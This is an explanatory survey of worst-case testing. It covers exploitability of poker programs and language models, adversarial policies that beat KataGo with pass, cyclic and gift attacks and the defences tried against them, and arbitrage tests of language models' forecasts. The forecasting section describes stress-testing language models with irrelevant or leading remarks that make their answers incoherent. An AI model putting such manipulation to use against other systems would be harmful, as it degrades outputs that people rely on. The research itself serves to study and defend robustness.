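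Every equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A best response to one player's equilibrium strategy therefore wins only what the other player was already getting, which is the value of the game. In Kuhn poker, that value is an average loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand for the first player, because acting first is a disadvantage.

### Searching the whole game

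Each player in Kuhn poker can face six situations with two choices in each, so each player has 2⁶ = 64 deterministic strategies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds best responses by trying all 64. Larger games need a method that builds the best response one decision at a time.

1. Walk through the game from the first deal. For each set of private cards the opponent might hold, keep track of the probability that the opponent would have reached this point with them.
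2. At the end of each possible hand, multiply the responder's winnings against each of those holdings by its probability, and add up the results.
3. Work backward. At the opponent's moves and at each deal of the cards, add up the values of the branches.
4. At the responder's own decisions, keep the move with the highest total.

The responder has to make the same move against all the opposing hands it can't tell apart. When it holds the jack in the first seat, it can't tell whether the nit has the queen or the king, so it must either bet against both or check against both. Betting is better, and averages −0.5. A cheat who saw the nit's card would bet against the queen and check against the king, and would average 0.

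Heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player version of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states. Visiting each once would take ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson and colleagues cut this to just over a day on 72 processors. Their program steps only through the public events, the bets and shared cards, and handles all 1,326 possible private holdings together. It can then look up the opponent's strategy once and reuse it for every holding the responder might have, which they estimate made the calculation 110 times faster. At a showdown, the program sorts the holdings by strength and uses the total probability of weaker, equal and stronger opposing holdings instead of comparing every pair. Treating equivalent suits as the same made the tree 21.5 times smaller, and the remaining work was split into 24,570 pieces that different processors could solve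 separately.

The researchers then calculated the exact exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, along with some trivial strategies.

| Strategy | Exploitability (milliblinds) | Result against Rockhopper |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135 | −3 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 141 | −1 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | 0 |
| GS6.IRO | 318 | −37 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 |
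| Littlerock | 422 | −77 |
| Always fold | 750 | – |
| Always call | 1,163 | – |
| Always raise | 3,698 | – |

Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean.IRO. PULPO, which won a separate event that rewarded total winnings against the whole field, was even more exploitable. For comparison, a strong professional aims to win about 50 milliblinds per game. A best response is computed with full knowledge of the opponent's strategy, and Johanson and colleagues doubt that anyone without that knowledge could have won 135 milliblinds per game from the least exploitable of these programs.

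The usual way to build such a program was to group similar cards, solve the resulting smaller game, and use its solution in the real one. Finer groupings gave less exploitable programs. But when the researchers left the solver running on a fixed grouping, the strategy eventually became more exploitable in the real game, even as it kept improving in the smaller one. This is a form of overfitting, which they could detect only because they could now measure exploitability in the real game.

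Most of this work uses counterfactual regret minimization. A program plays against itself repeatedly and records, for each decision, how much more it would have won with each of the other actions. It then chooses actions in proportion to these accumulated regrets. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used a version of this method to produce Cepheus, a strategy for heads-up limit hold'em that took more than 900 processor-years to compute and fills 11 terabytes. Its exploitability is 0.986 milliblinds per game. They called the game essentially solved because a lifetime of perfect play against Cepheus would not be enough to show with statistical confidence that it can be beaten.

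### Local best response

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of their chips. The two-player version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to search in full, compared with about 10¹⁴ for limit hold'em. *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a substitute for a full search that requires much less computation. It plays ordinary hands against a program and looks one move ahead, with access to the program's strategy but not its cards.

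1. At the deal, treat every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, multiply the probability of each pair by the probability that the program would act that way with it. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
3. On your own turn, work out your chance w of winning if nobody bets again, over all the ways the remaining shared cards could fall.
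4. Value a call at w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of calling.
5. For each bet size, work out the probability f that the program folds, and your chance w′ of winning against the cards it would keep playing. Value the bet at f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + bet) − (1 − w′) × (cost of calling + bet)].
6. Make the move with the highest value, or fold if no value is above zero.

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, there is nothing to call and w is 30%. Checking is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 big blinds. If a bet of 10 would make the program fold 60% of the time and leave a 10% chance of winning when it doesn't fold, the bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10) = 3.2, so local best response bluffs.

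The assumption that nobody will bet again is usually wrong, but it can only reduce the exploiter's winnings. Local best response follows the rules of the game, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability, apart from sampling noise.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs built for the competition, plus one that distinguished every possible combination of cards but considered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything.

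| Program | Loss when the exploiter could only fold or call (milliblinds) | Largest loss found (milliblinds) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |
| Program with all card combinations | −424 | 2,403 |
| Always fold | – | 750 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition, where fewer than 24 milliblinds separated the top three. Against a worst-case opponent, both would have lost far less by folding every hand. Folding every hand loses exactly 750 milliblinds per hand, while the estimates of the programs' losses can only be too low. Most of the weakness came from grouping cards together, since the competition programs lost heavily even to an exploiter that never bet.

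The results depend heavily on how the tester sets up the exploiter. It won only 619 milliblinds from Hyperborean 2013 when it could choose among 56 bet sizes from the first round, but 5,062 when it had to check or call through the first two rounds. A true best response never does worse with more options, but local best response is greedy and bets before it has enough information about its opponent's cards.

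Local best response can also miss a weakness. In a version of the game limited to the same four actions, a full best response would have won 90 milliblinds from the program that distinguished all card combinations, but local best response lost 536. When it could use other bet sizes, local best response won 2,403, because the program had to treat each of those bets as one of the four actions. A tester who used only the four actions would have thought the program nearly unexploitable.

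### Training an exploiter

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb specific to poker, which Timbers and colleagues replaced with learning. Finding the best reply to an agent that never changes its strategy is a single-player problem, so standard reinforcement learning applies. Their exploiter, approximate best response, samples the agent's hidden cards from the exact probabilities implied by that agent's strategy and moves so far. It searches possible continuations and trains a neural network on the results to guide later searches.

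Against an agent that plays at random in Leduc poker, a six-card game with two betting rounds, the exploiter found 99.6% of the true exploitability when it stored values in a table and 86% when it used a neural network. In a much larger version of Texas hold'em, it found 99% for the random agent, while local best response found 65%. Against an agent that always calls, local best response found 99% and the exploiter 69%, because this agent plays exactly as local best response's rule of thumb assumes.

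Approximate best response, which learns to exploit its opponent, took 150 seconds in Leduc poker, where an exact best response takes 30 microseconds to compute. The method is worthwhile only in games that are too large for an exact answer, and there it can fail without warning. In chess, the exploiter learned to beat an early version of an AlphaZero program but not the versions with more training. The researchers think it never won a game against those versions and so had nothing to learn from. We can't tell from this result whether the later versions were hard to exploit or the search never got started. In Go, the same method beat a strong program by exploiting its mistakes about when to end the game.

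### The price of playing safe

An equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit opponents' mistakes. Against the Kuhn poker nit, it wins nothing on average, although a quarter of a chip per hand is available. Against a player who always folds, it wins 0.14 chips of a possible 1. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues found that a near-perfect equilibrium strategy won only 30% of the possible winnings against a weak learning agent.

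Murgoci and colleagues trained a program, AlphaExploitem, that remembers earlier hands against the same opponent. It won about 0.38 chips per hand from seven weak Kuhn poker players. An equilibrium strategy averages 0.08 against the same players, and the maximum possible is about 0.41. When the researchers hid the earlier hands from the program, its winnings dropped to 0.09.

Exploiting others can make a player exploitable. The best response in the table above bluffs with every jack. An opponent who knows this can call with the queen and, when acting first, check with the king and wait for the bluff. By the same kind of calculation as before, this opponent wins 5/12 of a chip per hand, or about 0.42. The best response to the nit is therefore more exploitable than the nit itself.

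Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, tried to limit this risk by training a Leduc poker program to stay closer to equilibrium when its opponent is hard to exploit. Against 12 opponents, the program won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium strategy did, but about two thirds of that gain came from one opponent who raised far too often. The program did worse than equilibrium against four of the 12, including a loss of 0.171 against a player who called slightly too often. Against an equilibrium opponent, it lost 0.05 more than equilibrium play would have.

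Playing against an equilibrium opponent is also a weak test of safety, because such an opponent doesn't punish predictable play. Murgoci and colleagues report that AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against an equilibrium opponent in Leduc poker, but this result puts no upper limit on how much a best response could win from AlphaExploitem.

### Three or more players

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will at least break even on average. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a chip. If all three toss fair coins, they are in equilibrium, because either choice averages zero against two players who are tossing coins. If all three always show heads, that is also an equilibrium, because anyone who switched alone would have to pay. But if two players always show heads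 and the third tosses a coin, the third loses a chip per round on average, even though each player's strategy comes from one of the two equilibria.

The formula in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages how much each player could gain by changing strategy alone, and it works for any number of players. Three coin-tossers score zero, but that doesn't mean one of them would be safe against a different pair of opponents. Yi and Yi (2025) note in *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* that the standard solver, counterfactual regret minimization, also has no proven guarantee of converging to an equilibrium when there are three or more players.

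Testers can still train an exploiter to play one seat. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes this test for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. As Solly trained, the exploiters' average winnings fell from about 1 unit per round to about 0.25. A player who won every round with a successful bid would average 2. In the three-player version, each exploiter played against two copies of Solly, so the test doesn't measure how much two opponents could win from a single copy.

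### Language models at the table

Researchers have tested recent language models mainly by having them play a program whose strategy is close to equilibrium. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had models play 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, their company's program. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) later tested newer models against the same program. It also gave the models advice written by expert players, chosen to fit each situation, and limited them to reasonable actions.

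| Player | Loss to GTO Wizard AI (milliblinds) | Loss with expert advice (milliblinds) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 | 57 |
| GPT-5.3 | 160 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 308 | – |
| Always fold | 646 | – |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 | – |

The models improved quickly. GPT-4 lost more than a player who folds every hand, while later models lost less than a quarter as much as such a player. Newer models have come out since, so these figures may overstate how badly current ones play. Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 mistook its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by confusing suited and unsuited ones. Claude Opus 4.6 once described its cards as a king and queen that matched nothing on the board when it had three fours.

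These figures don't measure exploitability, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. It took only 646 milliblinds from the player who always folds, when a best response would take 750. Provost and colleagues point out that a near-equilibrium opponent penalises only moves that are bad in themselves. It doesn't penalise good moves made in the wrong proportions, just as a rock-paper-scissors player who always throws rock loses nothing on average to an opponent who plays randomly. GPT-5.3 made this second kind of mistake. After an opening bet, it raised only with its very best cards, so an observant opponent could fold to its raises. The researchers consider the models "likely highly exploitable".

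A program's loss to GTO Wizard AI is a lower bound on its exploitability, which could be many times larger. For example, Slumbot lost 194 milliblinds per hand to GTO Wizard AI, but local best response won 4,020 per hand from a 2016 version of Slumbot. Expert advice may therefore have made the language models better players without making them much harder to exploit. Li and colleagues have published their code, so an opponent can study the advice in advance.

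Measuring a language model's exploitability in full no-limit hold'em would be expensive. Each time local best response evaluates a bet, it requires an estimate of how the model would act with each of up to 1,326 pairs of cards. Provost and colleagues paid about 38 cents per hand to test GPT-5.4. Even with a single bet size, local best response could raise that to about $500 per hand, or $2.5 million for 5,000 hands. A smaller game would be far cheaper to test. Kuhn poker has only 12 situations, so a tester could present each one to the model many times, estimate how often it bets, and compute the best response exactly.

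## Adversarial policies against Go programs

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to compute a best response. Testers instead train an adversarial policy, a strategy for beating one particular agent, often without being good at the game. Its results give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, just as local best response's winnings do in poker.

A high win rate against a Go program doesn't by itself show that the program plays badly, because a single winning line might beat even a strong program every time, as in chess. Wang and colleagues, who attacked the leading open-source program KataGo, therefore also tracked how much computing the attack needed and whether the adversary was a weak player. An adversary trained for longer than KataGo might win because it is better at Go, but one that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs must be exploiting a specific weakness.

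### How KataGo chooses its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. KataGo then refines both with a tree search.

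1. From the current position, follow promising moves for both sides until you reach a position that the search hasn't examined. A move is promising if the network gave it a high probability or if it has led to good positions so far.
2. Use the network to estimate who is winning there.
3. Update the value of every move along the way.
4. Repeat many times, then choose a move based on the results.

Without search, the version that Wang and colleagues attacked played about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. They estimate that it was much stronger than any human with 4,096 repetitions of the search, called visits, per move.

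KataGo learns by playing against itself. After each batch of games, the training process adjusts the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves that the search chose. A better network makes the search stronger, which then produces better games to learn from. In an idealised form, self-play approaches an unexploitable equilibrium. By 2022, KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor, so its most obvious weaknesses should have disappeared.

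### Training the adversary

The researchers needed only a copy of KataGo whose network they could run on any position. The copy was frozen, so it did not learn from the games it lost.

The adversary had the same general design as KataGo but started with random weights. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

In ordinary self-play, the search uses one network to predict both players' moves. The adversary's search used the adversary's network on the adversary's turns and KataGo's network on KataGo's turns, so it could find lines of play in which KataGo's network would fail to respond to a threat. The researchers mostly used a version that needed less computation because it sampled KataGo's moves directly from its network, without running KataGo's search. A more accurate version ran KataGo's whole search each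 time the adversary's search considered a reply, which multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

An adversary that loses every game has little to learn from, so the researchers started training it against an early version of KataGo, whose developers publish its whole training history. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a later version or gave KataGo more search, eventually reaching 131,072 visits per move.

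### The pass attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. Its training took 20.4 processor-days, or 0.13% of the processor time used to train KataGo. The adversary took a small corner of the board and left some stones scattered through the much larger area that KataGo surrounded. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were doomed and remove them before counting. But KataGo trained under the Tromp–Taylor rules, written for computers, which leave every stone on the board and give a player an empty area only if no opposing stones border it. KataGo passed too early, the adversary also passed, and the game ended. The adversary scored its corner, while its scattered stones prevented KataGo from scoring most of the rest.

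KataGo lost under the same rules used in its training, although a human might call the loss a technicality.

The researchers fixed the weakness by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it exploited a different weakness.

### The cyclic attack

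The second adversary took 2,223 processor-days to train, or 14% of KataGo's own training. It wins by capturing a ring of stones.

1. The adversary builds a small group in an area that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside.
4. The adversary fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

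KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

The attack also works on the unpatched program, even when that program searches much more than it needs to beat any human.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
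|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

If the players alternate colours, two perfect players would each win half of their games, so a 97.3% win rate is 47.3 percentage points above the baseline, out of a possible 50. The win rate at ten million visits is less certain because it comes from only 50 games, but the true rate is very likely above 57%. At that setting, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so more search helps but isn't a practical defence. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and more visits didn't improve its results.

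### Weak players that beat a strong one

The adversary is so bad at Go that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and by his own description a weak amateur, beat it. The results form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. This cycle exists even though KataGo was far stronger than any human. Other researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger.

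The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but an opponent that loses to amateurs would normally have no chance against such programs.

People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have used the attack against several more programs.

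The title of one post about these games, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, is true if a superhuman program has to beat every human whatever strategy they use. KataGo's advantage in ordinary games was real, but we can infer very little from it about how the program does against an opponent looking for its worst mistakes.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move.

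This was an adaptive attack, meaning one developed or retrained against the defended version of a system. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) used adaptive attacks to test three kinds of defence.

The first defence was KataGo's own method of training on chosen positions, which by then had continued for much longer. The original adversary won 0% of games against the defended program, but after retraining it won 92% with a slight variation on the same strategy. The retraining took 8% as much computation as the defence. KataGo's developers then added positions from the new attacks to the training, but the researchers trained another adversary that beat the updated network by building a larger, more oblong ring.

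The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then retrained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ability to play normally. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries. But it was still beaten by the last adversary, which used 26% as much computing as KataGo, and by a new adversary trained outside the arms race, which used less than 5%.

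The third defence tested whether the vulnerability came from the convolutional networks that KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used. These networks combine information from neighbouring points at each step, so a large ring might be hard for them to recognise because information about it has to pass through many steps. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits per move and won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of its games to a retrained cyclic adversary, and the original adversary, which had never played it before, won 2.5%.

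The table lists the main results. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same project by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Attack trained against it | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
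| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these settings exceed the 64 visits that Tseng and colleagues estimate KataGo needs to be superhuman, though the vision transformer needs far more. The defences made attacks harder without stopping them. The newly trained adversary did well at 512 visits but almost never won at 4,096, whereas the original attack on the undefended program had quickly begun to work at higher levels of search.

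In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back. But the superko rule forbids any move that would repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary has arranged the stones so that the recapture would do this. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had trained under the superko rule, and its network's input even includes a list of the moves the rule forbids. Training this adversary took 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

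Another defence, from Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *ResTNet*, alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers. They tested it against the original cyclic adversary, playing 30 games from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70.44% of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. The mixed network was also stronger in ordinary play. The published version, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues), reports that the mixed network won 60.9% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional one.

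These results are promising, but the adversary had trained against KataGo, not the mixed network. KataGo's first defence looked even better by this measure, but the attack recovered once the adversary retrained. The mixed network also learned from human games instead of self-play, so its lower loss rate may not carry over to a program trained like KataGo.

### Why the programs misjudge rings

KataGo's creator, David Wu, gives a partial explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. An eye is an empty point enclosed by a group's own stones, and a group with two real eyes is safe from capture. To tell a real eye from a false one, players look at the four points diagonally next to it. The eye is usually false if the opponent controls two or more of them. This rule can fail when a group forms a loop, because its stones may stay connected around the loop. The network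 probably learned similar rules of thumb from ordinary groups and applies them to loops, where they fail.

Self-play did little to correct the error because rings are rare. According to a comment on the post *Go has been un-solved*, rings appeared in an estimated share of much less than a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games before the developers added them on purpose. Once the share reached a few tenths of a percent, the network's evaluation of many such positions changed dramatically within two months.

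More examples don't solve the whole problem, because rings vary in so many ways. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer lists some of the differences that matter, including the size of the ring, whether it has an eye, how many liberties each group has, and whether the group inside is alive. Ten such features with two possibilities each would give 1,024 kinds of position. Each adversary finds only one or two kinds that KataGo gets wrong, since it has no reason to find more. This would explain why Tseng and colleagues kept finding new cyclic attacks after each defence. To a human, the new versions look much alike, and none is noticeably harder to defend against.

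The same developer attributes the gift attack to another rare exception. The superko rule almost never affects which move is best, and the arrangement of stones used in the attack is usually harmless. When the developer switched the rule on and off in these positions, the network's predictions didn't change. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so moderate search can correct it. Mistakes involving a ring are much harder to correct this way.

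### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has begun using transformer networks since these tests. Its training site reports that the first official release to support them came out on 29 July 2026, and that self-play began switching to them in late August. The developers describe the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and one is now KataGo's highest-rated network.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the cyclic or gift attacks on the new networks. The most recent KataGo network in the published attacks dates from May 2024. Transformers may still have the weakness, since a vision transformer lost 78% of its games to a retrained attack. The old win rates may no longer apply, though, because the new networks are stronger, have a different design and follow years of extra training on rings. Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast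 majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved.

In July 2026, KataGo lost a three-game match to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't compute during his turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers chose these conditions to give both sides a roughly equal chance, because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

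Shin won without using the cyclic attack. In the second game, Shin used a long, complicated opening to settle much of the board early, then tried to protect the initial lead. The match is therefore evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength with limited thinking time, but provides almost no evidence about its worst case. The world's best player needed a two-stone head start to win by good play, whereas Pelrine, an amateur, had been able to give an earlier KataGo nine stones and still win with the cyclic attack.

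### A defect in judgement, or the price of standing still?

One could argue that KataGo lost because the conditions were unfair. The cyclic adversary's training would have taken a single processor about six years, all against one opponent that never learned from its defeats. No human champion faces anything similar. A champion who lost to a strange trick would study the game and avoid the trick next time, but a program with fixed weights can lose to it thousands of times. The defended programs usually beat the attacks they had trained against and lost mainly to attacks retrained against them. If KataGo could have kept learning during the attack, the adversary might never have caught up. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep learning as a possible way forward.

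A defender of KataGo could add that a network of limited size should concentrate on positions that occur in practice. Until someone looked for them, rings hardly ever decided a game, so ignoring them did little harm. This argument resembles bounded optimality, which allows for limited computing resources. But it isn't clear that KataGo had to neglect rings to play ordinary games well. Its developers corrected many of the errors by changing a tiny share of its training games, and designed the change to preserve its ordinary strength. In Go, playing well on average also doesn't inherently conflict with playing well in the worst case, because a perfect player would do both.

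The best evidence for a defect comes from cases where the attacker had not practised against the target. Pelrine learned the method from game records and used it against Leela Zero, which the adversary had never trained against. Programs also misjudge rings in test positions that people set up by hand, without an adversary. Both players can see the whole board, so the adversary has no private information about the position. When KataGo estimates a 99% chance of winning a lost game, that estimate is wrong regardless of how long its opponent has trained.

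Practice still explains much of the adversary's success, since its win rate fell from over 97% against KataGo to about 5% against programs it hadn't trained on. Tseng and colleagues use two standards that help to separate the effect of practice from that of bad judgement. A program is "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. It has high "training-compute robustness" if training an adversary to beat it takes a lot of computing. Every defended program they tested failed the first standard, which supports the charge of bad judgement. The defences made some progress on the second, which is a matter of degree. After the nine-round arms race, a newly trained adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, but the games it won at lower visit counts still ended with the capture of a ring that a human amateur would have known to save.

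## Betting against language models' forecasts

A linear program can find the best bets against a list of stated probabilities exactly, so a tester doesn't have to train an adversary. Training the one that beats KataGo with rings took more than 2,000 processor-days. Researchers have used linear programs to measure how exploitable language models' forecasts are. They ask a model many logically related questions and treat its answers as prices for bets. Nobody trades at these prices, so the profits are hypothetical and serve only as a measure of incoherence.

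### Fourteen questions about tomorrow's return

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on stock returns. They drew 50 trading dates from late 2025 and two stocks for each date, giving 100 "stock-days". For each stock-day, they gave each model the stock's last 60 daily returns, without its name, and asked it to forecast the next day's return. They split the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation (a measure of the stock's usual variation) on either side. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events.

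The researchers asked the model each question in a new session, with no access to the other questions or answers, because questions from different users would arrive that way. They collected 365,100 answers across all their experiments.

One particularly incoherent set of answers gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to a return in either range. The first two add to 0.7833, so the third is too high by 0.0334. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the first two events and sell a third of a ticket on the combined event. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the bettor keeps a third of the gap, or 0.0111 per unit staked.

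The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. A bettor could make an average arbitrage profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked against it, and the profit reached 1 cent on only six of the 100 stock-days. Rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents. The average profit against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, was 19.9 cents. Making Mistral's answers coherent would require changing at least one of the 14 by about 20 percentage points on a typical stock-day. The profit against a forecaster who answered 50% to every question would be 25 cents, because a bettor could sell one ticket on each of the four ranges for $2 in total and pay out only $1.

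The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157 (lower is better). The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed in arbitrage profit, the measure of coherence, by more than chance would explain, but only 32 did in Brier score. Several models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could have improved their accuracy.

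### Coffee, batteries and headlines

The researchers then varied the questions, using only GPT-OSS-120B. Adding 16 questions about two stocks' joint behaviour raised the arbitrage profit by 0.24 cents, more than the model's baseline score. Part of this increase might reflect the larger number of questions, so the researchers also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were logically related. The more closely related sets still gave higher profits, by 0.1 cents for questions about two stocks and 0.2 cents for questions about two days.

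The wording and grouping of the questions also mattered.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Add how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count those frequencies itself and then adjust them | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
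| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Add an irrelevant remark from the user | Usually higher, by up to about ten times |

The irrelevant remarks included having had coffee that morning and having a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases came from remarks that the user felt optimistic about the stock, or knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. Mentioning 70% could create incoherence by pulling every answer towards that number. If an event and its complement both move towards 70%, their probabilities add up to more than 1. The effect of the coffee remark is harder to explain. Each experiment attached the same remark to every question, whereas a real adversary could pick a different remark for each one, and might do better.

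Randomness was not the main cause of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions reduced the incoherence only slightly. When all 14 questions appeared in one prompt, the incoherence fell to roughly the level that rounding would produce. The model could therefore answer these questions coherently, but didn't when they were asked one at a time.

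Because the test doesn't need outcomes, the researchers also asked about returns 2, 5 and 10 years ahead. The average profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents for all three periods. They haven't shown that the models would rank in the same order under other prompts or outside the stock market.

### Elections, wars and news

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested models on questions from prediction markets and news articles. They used ten checks, each based on a law of probability. One requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 100%. Another requires the probability of A and B together to equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A.

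The bettor trades with a market maker whose prices move as the bettor buys, so the measure doesn't need a cap on stakes. The measure also gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Suppose one model gives 50% to a question and 60% to its negation, and another gives 89% and 1%. Both totals are ten points off 100%, and at fixed prices both errors are worth 5 cents per dollar staked to the bettor. Under the market-maker measure, the first is worth 0.010 and the second 0.057.

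The researchers counted a check as failed if the profit was at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit from a pair of forecasts of 50% and 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks on the market questions.

More consistent forecasters were more accurate. The combined arbitrage measure correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. But part of this reflects general ability, since error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The correlations for individual checks varied widely. They were 0.92 and 0.71 for the conditional probability check, but 0.60 and −0.36 for the negation check. On news questions, models that did better on the negation check tended to be slightly worse forecasters.

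*From Prompts to Posteriors*, an October 2026 study of whether models can update their beliefs correctly within a conversation, also looked for Dutch books. In separate chats, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and a non-Democrat a 55% chance. It put the chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas by the end of October 2026 at 60%, but the chance that Russia would control at least 75% of it by then at 80%.

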